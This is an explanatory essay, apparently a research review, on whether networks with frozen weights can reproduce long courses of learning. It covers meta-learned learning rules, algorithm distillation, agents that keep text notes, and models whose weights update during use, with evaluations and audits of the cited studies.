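In *DMFT analysis of Hopfield network with plasticity*, Hara and Kabashima (2026) replaced the random J with connections that store memories. A Hopfield network can recover a stored pattern from an imperfect cue because its activity moves towards the pattern. Hara and Kabashima found that moderate plasticity during recall lets the network recover patterns from worse cues and with more patterns stored. If the plasticity is too strong, the network stores the faulty cue and recall gets worse.

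They also describe a closely related study by Del Gaudio, Ghimenti and Ganguli, who compared an analysis of the network's resting points with one of its running dynamics. The resting-point analysis predicted that plasticity would only slightly shift the limit of successful recall, but the analysis of the dynamics showed that plasticity could stabilise a transient recall beyond that limit. Analysing the resting points alone therefore underestimated what the network could do while its connections were changing.

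Chaotic activity can also be frozen without changing the connections. *Freezing chaos without synaptic plasticity* (Huang and Huang, 2025) adds a feedback term that drives a random network to reduce half its squared speed, essentially the quantity q that Sussillo and Barak's optimiser reduces when it searches for fixed points. In a network of 1,000 units with g = 2, switching on the term slowed the activity almost to a stop, and switching it off brought the chaos back. Above about g = 8, the network stayed chaotic even with the term on. Because the connections stayed fixed, comparing the weights before and after the switch would show no difference.

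### From random networks to trained models

These are idealised networks, not trained language models. Clark and Abbott's network has no task, training or external input. Dahmen adds that it leaves out the brain's discrete spikes, structured connections and different classes of neuron. The mean-field results describe the limit of infinitely many units, and smaller networks can behave differently, for example by settling after a period of chaos.

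Clark and Abbott's model resembles the fast-weight layers of some language models. The matrix A decays and gains a product of two activity vectors, much as RetNet's memory decays and gains a product of a value and a key. Clark and Abbott note that their model is essentially a continuous-time version of an earlier recurrent network with fast weights. But J is random, whereas a layer's slow weights are trained. Fournier and colleagues also compare their procedure to test-time training, but they do not test it on a language model.

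We therefore can't use the random networks to estimate how often a snapshot of a trained model will be misleading. You could test a model by starting two copies from the same weights, optimiser state and activations, then giving both the same inputs with updates switched off in one. The time before their outputs diverge would show how long the snapshot remains a good substitute on those inputs. If the model's outputs affect its later inputs, you would also have to let each copy's outputs affect its own inputs, because a small difference in one answer could change what the model learns afterwards.

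## Whether a frozen network can reproduce a long course of learning

A frozen copy of a learning network soon behaves differently from the original because it has stopped learning. A different frozen network might match the learner if someone trained it to imitate both how the learner behaves and how it improves. This network's activations would have to hold whatever the learner stores in its weights. The frozen recurrent networks that played slot machines did something like this for 100 pulls, but many learning algorithms run for millions of steps, each building on the last.

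Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in early 2026 that no frozen network will reproduce a long course of learning in practice. His argument started a long discussion, and several experiments on small networks provide relevant evidence.

### The case against imitation

Byrnes uses the example of DQN, a game-playing agent whose weights change as it learns. Suppose you record DQN learning the game Breakout from scratch over a million steps, and train a transformer to predict each move. You then freeze the transformer and let it play on, making whatever move it predicts. If DQN kept learning, it might find strategies that appear nowhere in the recording. Byrnes thinks the frozen transformer would not, even with a context window of ten million moves.

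Byrnes's reason is that training can only find the transformer that best imitates DQN, and even that one may not be very close. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would eventually settle on DQN's own code, including the part that updates the weights, and would then keep improving as DQN does. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it, with weights that really change. He applies this to every way of training the transformer, including reinforcement learning.

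DQN and its training code together still form a fixed recurrent system, but Byrnes doubts that a frozen transformer's update rule can do what DQN's does.

He accepts that frozen models can imitate short stretches of learning, such as the few gradient steps that von Oswald's team found in small transformers. He also accepts that a language model could in principle emulate any computer, as proofs about prompts that act as programs show. He considers this second point trivial, because the model could follow the instructions without understanding what they compute. The dispute is therefore about whether training would produce a good imitator, and how much computation that imitator would need.

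### Linear algebra from a textbook

Byrnes also proposes a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A person could succeed after weeks or months of study, which he attributes to changes in the person's brain during learning. He says that nobody has run the experiment.

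His explanation is that the concepts build on each other. You can't understand eigenvectors without knowing what it means to multiply by a matrix, and you can't understand that without knowing what a matrix is. A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through its layers, and within that pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. What layer 7 works out about one sentence can't reach layer 4 at a later sentence. If each new concept takes several layers to work out, the model may run out of layers before it gets to eigenvectors.

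The number of layers is a looser limit than it seems, because a transformer processes all parts of a text at once. Suppose a prompt contains a chain of 1,024 entries, each pointing to the one before. In one layer, every entry can copy the pointer of the entry it points to, so that it now points two places back. The next layer makes that four, and ten layers make it 1,024. Some learning allows a similar shortcut. After n presentations of the pair (1, 2), the one-weight learner's weight is 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so you can calculate the millionth weight without computing the 999,999 before it. But no such formula is known for DQN, and nobody knows how far one could shorten the steps needed to understand a textbook.

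### Notes, caches and learning rules

The depth limit applies to a single forward pass. A model that writes out its reasoning turns the result of its last layer into a token, which its first layer reads on the next pass. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a computation can run through a million layers in sequence. Some people in the discussion therefore thought a model could write itself a good explanation of matrices and use it to work out eigenvectors.

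Byrnes answers that such notes would be no different from more textbook pages. The books already contain good explanations, and the model would read its own notes with the same weights, again in one pass. If no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never seen linear algebra, the model couldn't write such a text either. The person who raised the objection agreed that current models are bad at this, but he thought reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one failed. Byrnes hasn't shown that no such explanation exists, so this part of the dispute is open.

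Writing tokens is also a slow way to pass on what a network has learned. A token chosen from 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits, so an imitator would need about a million tokens to write out a million 16-bit weights, and another million after every update. To avoid this, it would have to find a much shorter description of what the learner knows.

The key-value cache avoids this bottleneck. The stored keys and values affect the computation for the next token much as changed weights would, so the cache entries at the end of a good explanation could hold a compact version of a new idea that the network can use at later tokens. Depth is again a problem, because each layer reads cache entries computed from the output of the layers below it. The early layers therefore have access only to entries that have had little processing.

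Others replied that the frozen weights need only hold a learning rule, since the activations could hold whatever the rule has learned, including linear algebra. One suggestion was to feed the last layer's output from the previous token into a transformer's first layer, which would allow long chains of steps without converting each one into words. Byrnes accepts that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle copy another learner's billion weights and update them in the same way. But he strongly doubts that training would find such a network, and he expects it to need many orders of magnitude more computation than the original learner. Experiments on small networks give some evidence on both points.

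### Backpropagation carried out by activations

Kirsch and Schmidhuber built a learner of this kind in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*. They used one tiny LSTM for each weight of an image classifier. The LSTMs share about 2,400 parameters, but each has its own state, and these states hold about 257,200 numbers in total. An ordinary recurrent network with N units has roughly N² weights and only N numbers in its state, so it has more room to memorise its training tasks than to learn new ones. Sharing the parameters makes the state much larger than the set of weights, which leaves more room for learning new tasks than for memorising old ones.

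In one experiment, they trained the shared parameters to copy backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Each LSTM had to keep a weight w and a bias b in its state. It had to compute tanh(x)w + b when an input x arrived, and change w and b as backpropagation would when an error came back. The training targets came from an ordinary network learning to recognise handwritten digits.

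Kirsch and Schmidhuber then froze the shared parameters and let the system learn from labelled images. It did so just by running forward, with no separate program computing gradients, though they did store some intermediate activations outside the network and feed them back. The system reached these accuracies:

| Classifier | Handwritten digits | Items of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 90% | 80% |
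| One hidden layer of 32 units | 87% | 76% |

The shared parameters had not been trained on clothing, so they must contain a fairly general learning rule. Ordinary gradient descent still did better. With the hidden layer, the error began to rise again during learning. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that small copying errors accumulate, or that the states drift outside the range covered in training. Either problem could get worse over a longer run.

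An evolutionary search also produced a new learning rule without being given one to copy. The search adjusted the shared parameters to reduce the total error over 500 images, starting from random states. The resulting rule learned digits faster than gradient descent that saw one image at a time. It also worked on unrelated tasks, such as judging whether a list of random numbers had a positive sum, and it was still working after 2,000 examples, four times the training length. An ordinary recurrent network overfitted badly in the same setting. The new rule learned by quick association, so after misclassifying a digit, it was nearly always right when the same digit came next. However, it stopped improving too early.

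At least for small problems, these results count against Byrnes's view that training won't find a learning rule that works in activations. They give some support to his point about the amount of computation needed, because the computation per weight grows with the square of the number of values in each LSTM's state. That number was 16 in the search for a new rule, and its square is 256.

Whether the system has learned digits or clothing shows only in the states, not in the 2,400 shared parameters.

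### Learning a new task without losing the old one

A long course of learning also has to preserve what the network learned early on. Networks that train on one task after another often lose the ability to do the earlier tasks, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) describes networks trained to avoid this without any outside learning algorithm.

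Their network uses a relative of the fast-weight layers in which a single matrix W does everything. For each input u, W produces an output o, a key k, a query q and a learning rate β, then changes itself:

(o, k, q, β) = W(t−1)u

W(t) = W(t−1) + σ(β)(W(t−1)φ(q) − W(t−1)φ(k))φ(k)ᵀ

Here σ turns β into a number between 0 and 1, and φ is softmax. This is the delta rule, with W computing its own target. W also contains the rows that compute the next key, query and learning rate, so each update changes how later updates are computed as well as what W stores. In these layers, training sets only the starting matrix W(0), so the trained numbers are the starting state of a system whose fixed rule is the formula.

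The network learned two tasks in a row, A and then B. Each was to sort images into five classes after seeing 15 labelled examples of each. Training minimised

loss = −log p(A | A) − log p(B | A, B) − log p(A | A, B)

where p(A | A, B) is the probability of the right label for a new image from task A after the network has read the examples for A and then B. Without the last term, accuracy on A fell to about 20% once the network had read B, which is no better than guessing. This forgetting became worse during training as the network got better at learning new tasks. With the last term included, the network kept its performance on A.

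Irie and colleagues also tested it on a standard benchmark that splits the ten digits into five pairs and presents the pairs one after another. In the easier version, the network has to say which member of a pair it sees. In the harder one, it has to name the digit. No method in the comparison could store old examples and train on them again:

| Method | Which of the pair | Which digit |
|---|---|---|
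| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation, which protects important weights | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| GeMCL, another method that learns how to learn | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Irie and colleagues' network | 84.5% | 84.3% |

A learning rule that works entirely in the state can therefore beat hand-designed ones at preserving old knowledge. But the network in the last row had trained on sequences of five tasks, the same number as in the test. In other tests with more varied images, accuracy on earlier tasks gradually fell as the network learned new ones. On a simplified version of a harder image benchmark it reached 68%, while methods built on pretrained models score 84 to 87% on the full version. Irie and colleagues also note that tasks with many more classes would require very long training sequences. If a network must be trained on sequences nearly as long as the ones it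 will face, preparing it for a million steps of learning will take an enormous amount of computation.

### A network that failed without changing connections

Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, compared networks with and without the ability to change their connections during use. Each network had 70 neurons. On every trial it received two signals, each 0 or 1, and had to output 0 or 1 after a short delay. The correct output followed one of 16 possible rules, which the network had to learn from feedback over 400 trials.

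The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i was

Wᵢⱼ + ΠᵢⱼPᵢⱼ

W and Π stayed fixed for all 400 trials, and Π set how much each connection could change. P started at zero and changed after each trial according to the reward. An evolutionary search set W and Π over 1,000 generations, using 14 of the rules. Miconi then tested the network on a rule left out of the search, which required it to report whether the two signals matched.

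The evolved network learned the new rule. When Miconi removed the term ΠᵢⱼPᵢⱼ and repeated the search, the network failed to learn even the training rules, although he had also switched to an easier test rule. A network with about twice as many neurons failed too. But when he let only the connections among ten neurons change, the network still learned, though less smoothly. This network could store information in about 175 numbers, counting neurons and changeable connections, compared with 150 in the larger network that failed, so extra storage can't explain most of the difference.

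Miconi thinks the networks without changing connections failed because their activations had to store both the signals within a trial and the rule across trials. The activations may also have faded too quickly. A neuron's activity in this model fades within about a tenth of a second unless other neurons sustain it, while the 400 trials last 400 seconds. The values in P don't fade, and an LSTM's needn't either, so an LSTM might have managed without changing connections. One failed search doesn't show that no suitable weights exist.

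The successful network is also a fixed recurrent system, with P as part of its state and W, Π and the plasticity formula as its rule. The experiment therefore shows that one kind of state was much easier to learn with than another, not that frozen systems can't learn.

Miconi found no obvious structure in the frozen parameters W and Π, but he could decode from the neurons' activity whether the two signals matched. After 400 trials, the decoded match signal was more stable around the time the network had to answer.

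### Imitating a recording of learning

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an experiment close to the one Byrnes describes:

1. Run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and save everything it does, from its first attempts to its best.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of the preceding history that covers more than one attempt.
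3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task, filling its context with its own actions and rewards.

The recorded agent improves over time, so the transformer must account for some of that improvement to predict the agent's actions accurately. Laskin and colleagues report that the frozen transformer got better at new tasks by trial and error, and needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated.

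*Caution when interpreting Deepmind's In-context RL paper* argued that the tasks were too alike to support this interpretation. In one set, the agent starts each attempt at the centre of a nine-by-nine room and has to find an invisible goal, and only the goal's location differs between tasks. The transformer can wander until its context contains a successful attempt, then go back to where it got the reward. No goal is more than eight steps from the centre, and an attempt lasts 20 steps, so one success is enough to solve the task from then on. This is a kind of learning, but it doesn't require anything like a general reinforcement learning algorithm.

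Byrnes agrees with the criticism and adds that learning faster than the teacher proves little. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding an opponent's weak point in a video game, you can win in minutes without learning anything about how to learn. He made a similar objection to *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which applies the method to a recurrent model. In its main comparison, he saw no learning curve on which the student did better than the teacher had done within the student's context.

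The criticism applies less well to Laskin and colleagues' bandit experiment. The odd-numbered arms were usually the rewarding ones in training, and the even-numbered arms were in testing. A transformer that had only learned to favour odd arms would have done badly, but theirs adapted better than a recurrent network trained directly on reward. However, the algorithm it imitated, UCB, needs little more than a count and an average for each arm, so this is a short course of learning with a small state.

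There is now more direct evidence that a frozen transformer can hold a reinforcement learning rule. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) derives weights that make a linear attention block carry out the updates of two standard methods, SARSA and actor-critic. Liang and Lai then trained models to imitate such updates on small random problems, each with a limited set of situations and actions. The trained weights had the same structure as the hand-derived ones, and the models performed well on new problems. Because the update rule itself was found in the trained weights, the result is much harder to explain as a trick for one kind of task. This counts against Byrnes's claim that nobody had demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning in any sense that matters, although the problems are still far simpler than Breakout.

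### New concepts and new proofs

Byrnes also says that language models fall back on familiar ideas when people use them for very original work, and that they struggle with large private codebases full of unusual conventions. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and he takes this as a sign that models use concepts well only if those concepts appeared in training. But companies would have good reason to buy data even if models could learn a new field from a prompt, because learning something once is more efficient than learning it again in every conversation.

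Some of these observations are hard to test. Someone objected that models now complete programming tasks that take people eight hours and involve learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. Almost any success can be explained this way if the training data is large enough. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters would know what they had left out of the training data.

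Mathematics offers a partial test. Byrnes says that mathematicians have been impressed by what language models can prove but haven't seen them invent useful new concepts. In reply, someone cited a system, new in early 2026, that checks a language model's proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Passing this check independently verifies a result, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose still needs experts to read it.

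But Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it contains a new idea. The person who cited the system agreed that it probably didn't demonstrate new concepts, so it doesn't refute Byrnes. Nor does it support him, because a system that proves things with existing concepts may still be able to invent others. His claim also describes the models of early 2026. A later model that introduced a concept mathematicians adopted would count against him only if it had developed the concept with its weights frozen.

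### Longer runs

How hard a learner is to imitate over a long run depends partly on how much each step relies on the one before. A bandit player can add up its wins and losses in any order. But Q-learning, the method behind DQN, estimates how good a situation is partly from its estimates for the situations that follow, so it has to get those right first.

Suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and gets a reward of 1 on leaving C. Each time it leaves a room, it sets that room's value to the reward it just received plus the current value of the next room. All the values start at 0:

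| After walk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward affects A's value only on the third walk, because C's value has to change first, and then B's. A transformer could find a shortcut in a corridor this simple. In a large game with changing strategies, the chains of updates are longer, and it is much less clear that a shortcut exists.

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this on a small scale by training transformers to imitate two bandit algorithms and Q-learning, then measuring how much the imitation deteriorated on longer runs. It worsened by 0.013 and 0.010 for the bandit algorithms and by 0.051 for Q-learning, and Q-learning deteriorated more in all five repetitions. This would be expected if serial steps are the difficulty, but the paper doesn't identify how the transformers carried out the algorithms.

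A frozen network can carry out a learning algorithm, and training can find such networks for small problems. The evidence covers hundreds or thousands of examples, usually from tasks similar in form to the training tasks. None of these experiments shows a frozen network that keeps building on its own discoveries for millions of steps. The failures in longer runs give some reason to doubt that scaling up the same methods would produce such a network, but they don't establish that it is impossible. Byrnes's estimate of the resources needed is a judgement and isn't derived from measurements.

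Byrnes suggests training a transformer only on recordings of a learner that end while the learner is still improving, then testing whether the frozen transformer goes on to do better than anything it was shown. The original learner would continue for just as long, for comparison. If the transformer levelled off where the recordings ended, it would have learned the learner's skills but not how the learner acquired them.

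## Agents with frozen weights and lasting notes

A network with frozen weights can keep what it learns in its activations or outside the network. Many language-model agents keep it outside, in notes that later runs read. In the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, an update to such an agent changes only the external state s, not the weights θ.

These agents look like the easiest learners to analyse as fixed recurrent systems, because much of their state is in plain English.

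### One cycle at a simulated bank

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested such an agent on 97 banking customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Another language model plays the customer. The agent starts without the bank's rules and has to look for them in about 700 policy documents. It succeeds at a task if the bank's database ends up in the right state.

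One cycle goes as follows:

1. **Act.** The agent talks to the customer, searches the policy documents and its notes, and changes the database.
2. **Receive feedback.** When the conversation is over, the benchmark checks the database and reports success or failure.
3. **Write.** The same model goes over the conversation with this feedback and saves a rule, usually of the form "WHEN the customer wants this THEN do that". It adds a title and a question that a future agent might search for.
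4. **Retrieve.** In a later conversation, the agent sends a search query, and the memory program returns the notes it ranks highest.
5. **Act again.** The agent continues with those notes in its context.

The state that lasts between conversations includes the text of the notes, a search index and an estimate of how far to trust each note, all kept by the memory program, Spark. Agents rate the notes they retrieve, and these ratings affect later rankings. Spark also merges duplicates, deletes old notes and writes new ones that generalise over groups of existing notes. The update rule F consists of the frozen model, its prompts, the harness and Spark's code.

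### What the notes added

Each task came up four times, and the agent went through all 97 before any of them came up again. The notes started empty. In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and after a failure it could record only what to avoid. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure and had to copy the decisive ones into a rule word for word. The team also froze the notes that each model had written from corrections and gave them to the other model to read:

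| Model | Source of the notes | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | no notes | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5's | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no notes | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
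| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large's | 31.4% | 46 |

Without notes, neither model improved from one trial to the next. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first trial, then 18, 16 and 23.

Because the tasks repeat, the notes might simply record the answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation before a rule in the notes can help. They also point out that the notes help a different model, but this is weak evidence because that model faced the same 97 tasks, and copied answers would help it too.

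The first-trial results also suggest that the lessons were specific to their tasks. By the time a late task first came up, the notes held lessons from most of the others, yet first-trial success was about the same as without notes. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each task tends to depend on its own rule. They say they didn't measure performance on unseen kinds of task. The study therefore shows that such an agent can improve at recurring tasks, but not that it improves at new ones. All three researchers work at The Memory Company, and Spark is their own system.

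### Solved tasks that the agent lost again

When Mistral Large learned from corrections, it often failed tasks it had just solved. In the published task-by-task results, it had 43 successes on the first three trials and failed the same task on the next trial after 15 of them. When it learned from verdicts alone, it failed after three of 26 such successes.

Some repeat successes need no memory, because certain tasks are easy for the model. After a success, Mistral Large succeeded again 61% of the time without notes and 65% of the time when it learned from corrections. By this measure, the corrections hardly made its successes more stable, though they also let it solve harder tasks, which it is more likely to fail later. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 70% without notes to 83% with corrections.

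Some individual results are odd. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one task three times out of four without notes and four times out of four with Mistral Large's notes, but never with its own. A bad note or a difficult run of simulated customers could explain this. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the notes kept changing between trials, so the cause is unclear. Identifying it would require keeping the notes fixed and changing one thing at a time.

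### Removing one note at a time

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, did this for four existing memory systems. They let an agent work through part of a series of tasks, froze its notes and split them into single claims. They then ran the agent on later tasks from the series, once with all the claims and once with one claim deleted. The contribution of claim a to the set of notes A is

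Δ(a) = average of [score(t | A) − score(t | A without a)]

where the average runs over those later tasks t on which the memory system would show the claim to the model. Huang and Ma repeated each comparison five times and called a claim harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for Δ(a) was below zero.

Suppose the five differences are −0.10, −0.06, −0.08, −0.12 and −0.04. Their average is −0.08, and the interval runs from about −0.12 to −0.04, so the claim counts as harmful. If the last difference were +0.06 instead, the average would be −0.06, but the interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.03, so the claim would not count as harmful.

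The percentages of harmful claims, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, were:

| System | What it stores | Database queries | COHORT | Codebase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | general-purpose memories | 11.7 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| ACE | a playbook that it keeps revising | 20.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 |
| Trace2Skill | skills drawn from past runs | 32.7 | 28.8 | 26.0 |
| SkillOpt | skills drawn from past runs | 25.9 | 26.1 | 28.0 |

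COHORT is one of the benchmark's task series. A claim with no effect would fail this test by chance about 2.5% of the time, so chance can't explain these rates.

Some harmful claims depend on information the agent won't have next time, and others don't fit the later tasks or have gone out of date. Huang and Ma illustrate this with a made-up database that labels finished orders "completed" until a redesign changes the label to "settled". After the redesign, an agent that had noted "all versions use the label completed" would write queries that fail.

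Their own system, RIKA, is designed to keep such claims out. It shows a claim to the agent immediately only if feedback from the environment directly establishes it. It withholds a generalisation until its evidence count reaches three. Each supporting run adds one and each contradicting run subtracts one. In the example, the count for the claim about "completed" goes from 1 to 2, then back to 1 after the redesign, so RIKA never shows it to the agent. With this rule, 3.7 to 6.2% of claims were harmful, compared with 16 to 22% when RIKA admitted every claim immediately.

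RIKA also had the highest overall score with each of four models, though it was best in only 14 of 24 combinations of model and task series. With Gemini 3 Flash on a poker series, every memory method, including RIKA, did worse than no memory.

Removing one claim at a time can miss harm that claims cause together. If two claims name the same wrong column, deleting only one changes nothing because the other remains. Testing every pair among 300 claims would take 44,850 comparisons, each with its own repetitions.

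Freezing the notes also hides any effect a claim would have had on notes the agent wrote later. To measure that, you would have to delete the claim and let the agent keep learning without it. Test-time training layers have the same problem, since deleting one token changes every later update.

### A score that rose with almost nothing verified

In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) set out to show that their agent learns from experience, then audited the result. The agent uses a frozen Qwen3-Coder-480B to translate database code from Oracle's dialect to PostgreSQL's. It saves the translations it makes during training and shows some of them to the model on later tasks, as examples if they passed an automatic check and as counter-examples if they failed. A small program also learns which of four prompting strategies to use.

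After each batch of training tasks, the team froze the agent and scored it on the same 367 test items. The score measures agreement with a reference example from PostgreSQL's documentation, which is usually on the same topic but isn't an exact translation.

| Training batches | Saved translations | Verified | Score | Strategy on every test item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.141 | checklist |
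| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.151 | checklist |
| 4 | 200 | 0 | 0.150 | checklist |
| 5 | 250 | 0 | 0.152 | examples |
| 6 | 300 | 0 | 0.153 | examples |
| 7 | 311 | 1 | 0.155 | examples |

Until the last batch, every saved translation was a failure, even though the rise looks like learning and the confidence interval for the overall gain excludes zero. After the fifth batch, the agent switched strategy on all the test items at once, and a bug in the new strategy's prompt removed the label that marked counter-examples as failures. When one translation finally passed the check, it became the only positive example for 97% of the test items.

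The content of the notes made a difference, since random or unrelated notes gave lower scores. The audit shows that this was because a note could carry something close to the answer. For 72% of the test items, the reference was also the reference for a training item. On all the test items, a version of the agent with a fixed strategy scored 0.015 higher than the same model without notes. On the 103 items without a shared reference, the difference was 0.002, with an interval that included zero. A program with no language model, which copied the reference of the most similar training item, scored 0.222, higher than every version of the agent.

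Grynets and colleagues then re-split the data so that no reference appeared in both training and test, and reran the agent. The average score still rose, from 0.149 to 0.178, but 88% of this gain came from 42 test items that shared a single reference. When the team counted each reference once, the gain was 0.005, and its interval included zero. This time no saved translation passed the check.

A rising curve therefore shows only that some change in the agent raised its score. To identify the change, the team read the agent's state at each checkpoint, including the number of verified translations, the examples shown to the model and the chosen strategy. They recommend reporting these details with any learning curve, along with the score of a program that simply copies. *Learning on the Job* includes no such program, though one that replayed the stored actions whenever a similar request came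 in would be a useful comparison.

The audit covers one model and one set of documents, and the agent never had enough successes to test its method of choosing rules. The audit therefore doesn't show that agents with notes can't learn.

### How far readable notes help

When an agent stores what it learns as text, people can read, correct or delete it, or restore an earlier version, without retraining the model. *From Storage to Experience*, a 2026 survey, calls learning through natural-language policies highly interpretable, which is true of the notes but less true of how the model uses them.

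*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered agents' stored experience to see whether their behaviour changed. The agents relied on raw records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed notes, which would be the easiest for a person to check. *REM* (2026) reports that agents mentioned only about half of the identifiers in a prose summary and a quarter of those in a raw record. The same memory also helped moderately capable agents but made the strongest ones worse.

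The wording and placement of notes also affect whether agents follow them. *Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) tested whether agents given corrections about one company applied them to another. Compliance was 55% when raw excerpts from earlier sessions were pasted in, and 95% when the corrections were rewritten as direct commands and each was inserted where it applied. The better system also stored and searched its records differently, so the wording alone may not explain the gap, but you clearly can't tell from a stored correction whether the agent will follow it.

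A note has no effect unless the search finds it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor give the example of a rule to write "USD" next to amounts, which has almost nothing in common with a question about a company called Beta. Adding unrelated notes can also make a search less reliable. Grynets and colleagues measured how much closer a query was to the right note than to the closest wrong one. This margin shrank by 54% as the collection grew from 12 to 1,200 entries, though most of the added entries were artificial. An inspector therefore has to test the search as well as read the notes. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that large collections of free text are hard to audit.

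Undoing a lesson is simple only if nothing else was built on it. When Spark writes a general note from several others, deleting a mistaken original may leave the mistake in the general one. Repeated rewriting makes this worse. In an experiment from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), accuracy was 43.2% for an agent that kept rewriting its notes, 50.0% for one that only added notes, and 76.6% for one that kept the raw records. RIKA avoids some of this by storing the source of every claim and rebuilding the text from scratch after each batch. You can also restore a complete earlier copy of the state, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since.

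Even a complete copy of the state leaves out the world that responds to the agent. The fixed rule F determines what the agent will do with a customer's reply, but not what the customer will say. F also doesn't guarantee that the feedback is right. In a separate study by Grynets and colleagues, 10 to 22% of the translations that PostgreSQL accepted gave results that contradicted Oracle's. An agent that treated acceptance as success would have saved those errors as good examples. Correct translations in that study rose from 98 of 216 to 167 of 224 over about four weeks, largely because engineers changed F by repairing the harness rather than through the agent's own learning.

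I think the best argument for text notes is that they make experiments easy. You can delete one claim, leave everything else alone and run the agent again. But the comparison is fair only if both runs start from the same situation. You can reset a benchmark's database, but a bank can't undo a conversation with a customer to find out how it would have gone without one of the notes.

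## Models whose weights are updated in use

Unlike agents that keep notes, some systems change their model's weights during use. The weights file that a developer releases for such a system is only its starting state.

At least one widely used product updates its model's weights while people are using it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote in September 2025 that it was retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions. Rolling out a new version and collecting the data for the next step took one and a half to two hours. But most of the detailed evidence comes from research prototypes, which change weights in several quite different ways.

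### Gradient steps on live feedback

Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, attach a very small learner to a frozen language model of about a billion parameters. Before the model's main layers process a vector h, the learner replaces it with

h + BAh

The matrix A computes four numbers from the 1,536 entries of h, and B turns those four numbers into a correction to h. A and B together hold 12,288 numbers, which are the only ones in the network that change during use. An earlier training stage sets their starting values, each batch of feedback updates them with a gradient step, and a reset restores the starting values.

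In one experiment, the model assigned probabilities to four short programs, only one of which did what the task required. Suppose each program has a probability of 0.25, and a test on example inputs gives error rates of 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The expected error is 0.5. The gradient for each program's score is its probability times the amount by which its error rate exceeds the expected error, which gives −0.125, 0.125, 0 and 0. A gradient step therefore pushes the first program's score up and the second's down, but only by changing A and B, which affect all four scores.

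After two such steps, the expected error on new inputs fell from 54.0% to 29.3%, averaged over three training runs. When Zou and Donz shuffled the error rates among the programs, the expected error rose to 57.7% instead, so the improvement came from the content of the feedback. A simple rule that picks the program with the fewest errors had an error of only 0.8%.

The second experiment was closer to real use. Zou and Donz replayed 3,321 automated test jobs from two public software projects, NumPy and pandas, in chronological order. When a job started, the model predicted whether it would end in success, failure, cancellation or something else. The result arrived only when the job finished, and then triggered an update. The score is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, so 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is complete confidence in a wrong one:

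| Predictor | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Model at its starting values | 0.127 |
| Model updated after every batch of results | 0.181 |
| Model updated on shuffled results | 0.331 |
| Mixture of four simple predictors | 0.102 |

Keeping the updates made the predictions worse in all three runs. On the pandas jobs, the updated model did better on failures and cancellations but much worse on successes, which made up most of the jobs.

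The first batch of pandas results shows one way an update can go wrong. It contained eight jobs, all with the result "other". A gradient step on those jobs should at least have improved the model's predictions for the same eight. Its error on them rose in every run:

| Run | Before the step | After the full step | After a tenth of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.84 | 2.81 |
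| 3 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 0.14 |

The step may have been too long, as it was for the one-weight learner when x was 3. That explanation fits the first and third runs, where a step one-tenth as long reduced the error, but it doesn't obviously fit the second. Zou and Donz did not separate the effect of step size from other possible causes, such as arithmetic rounding.

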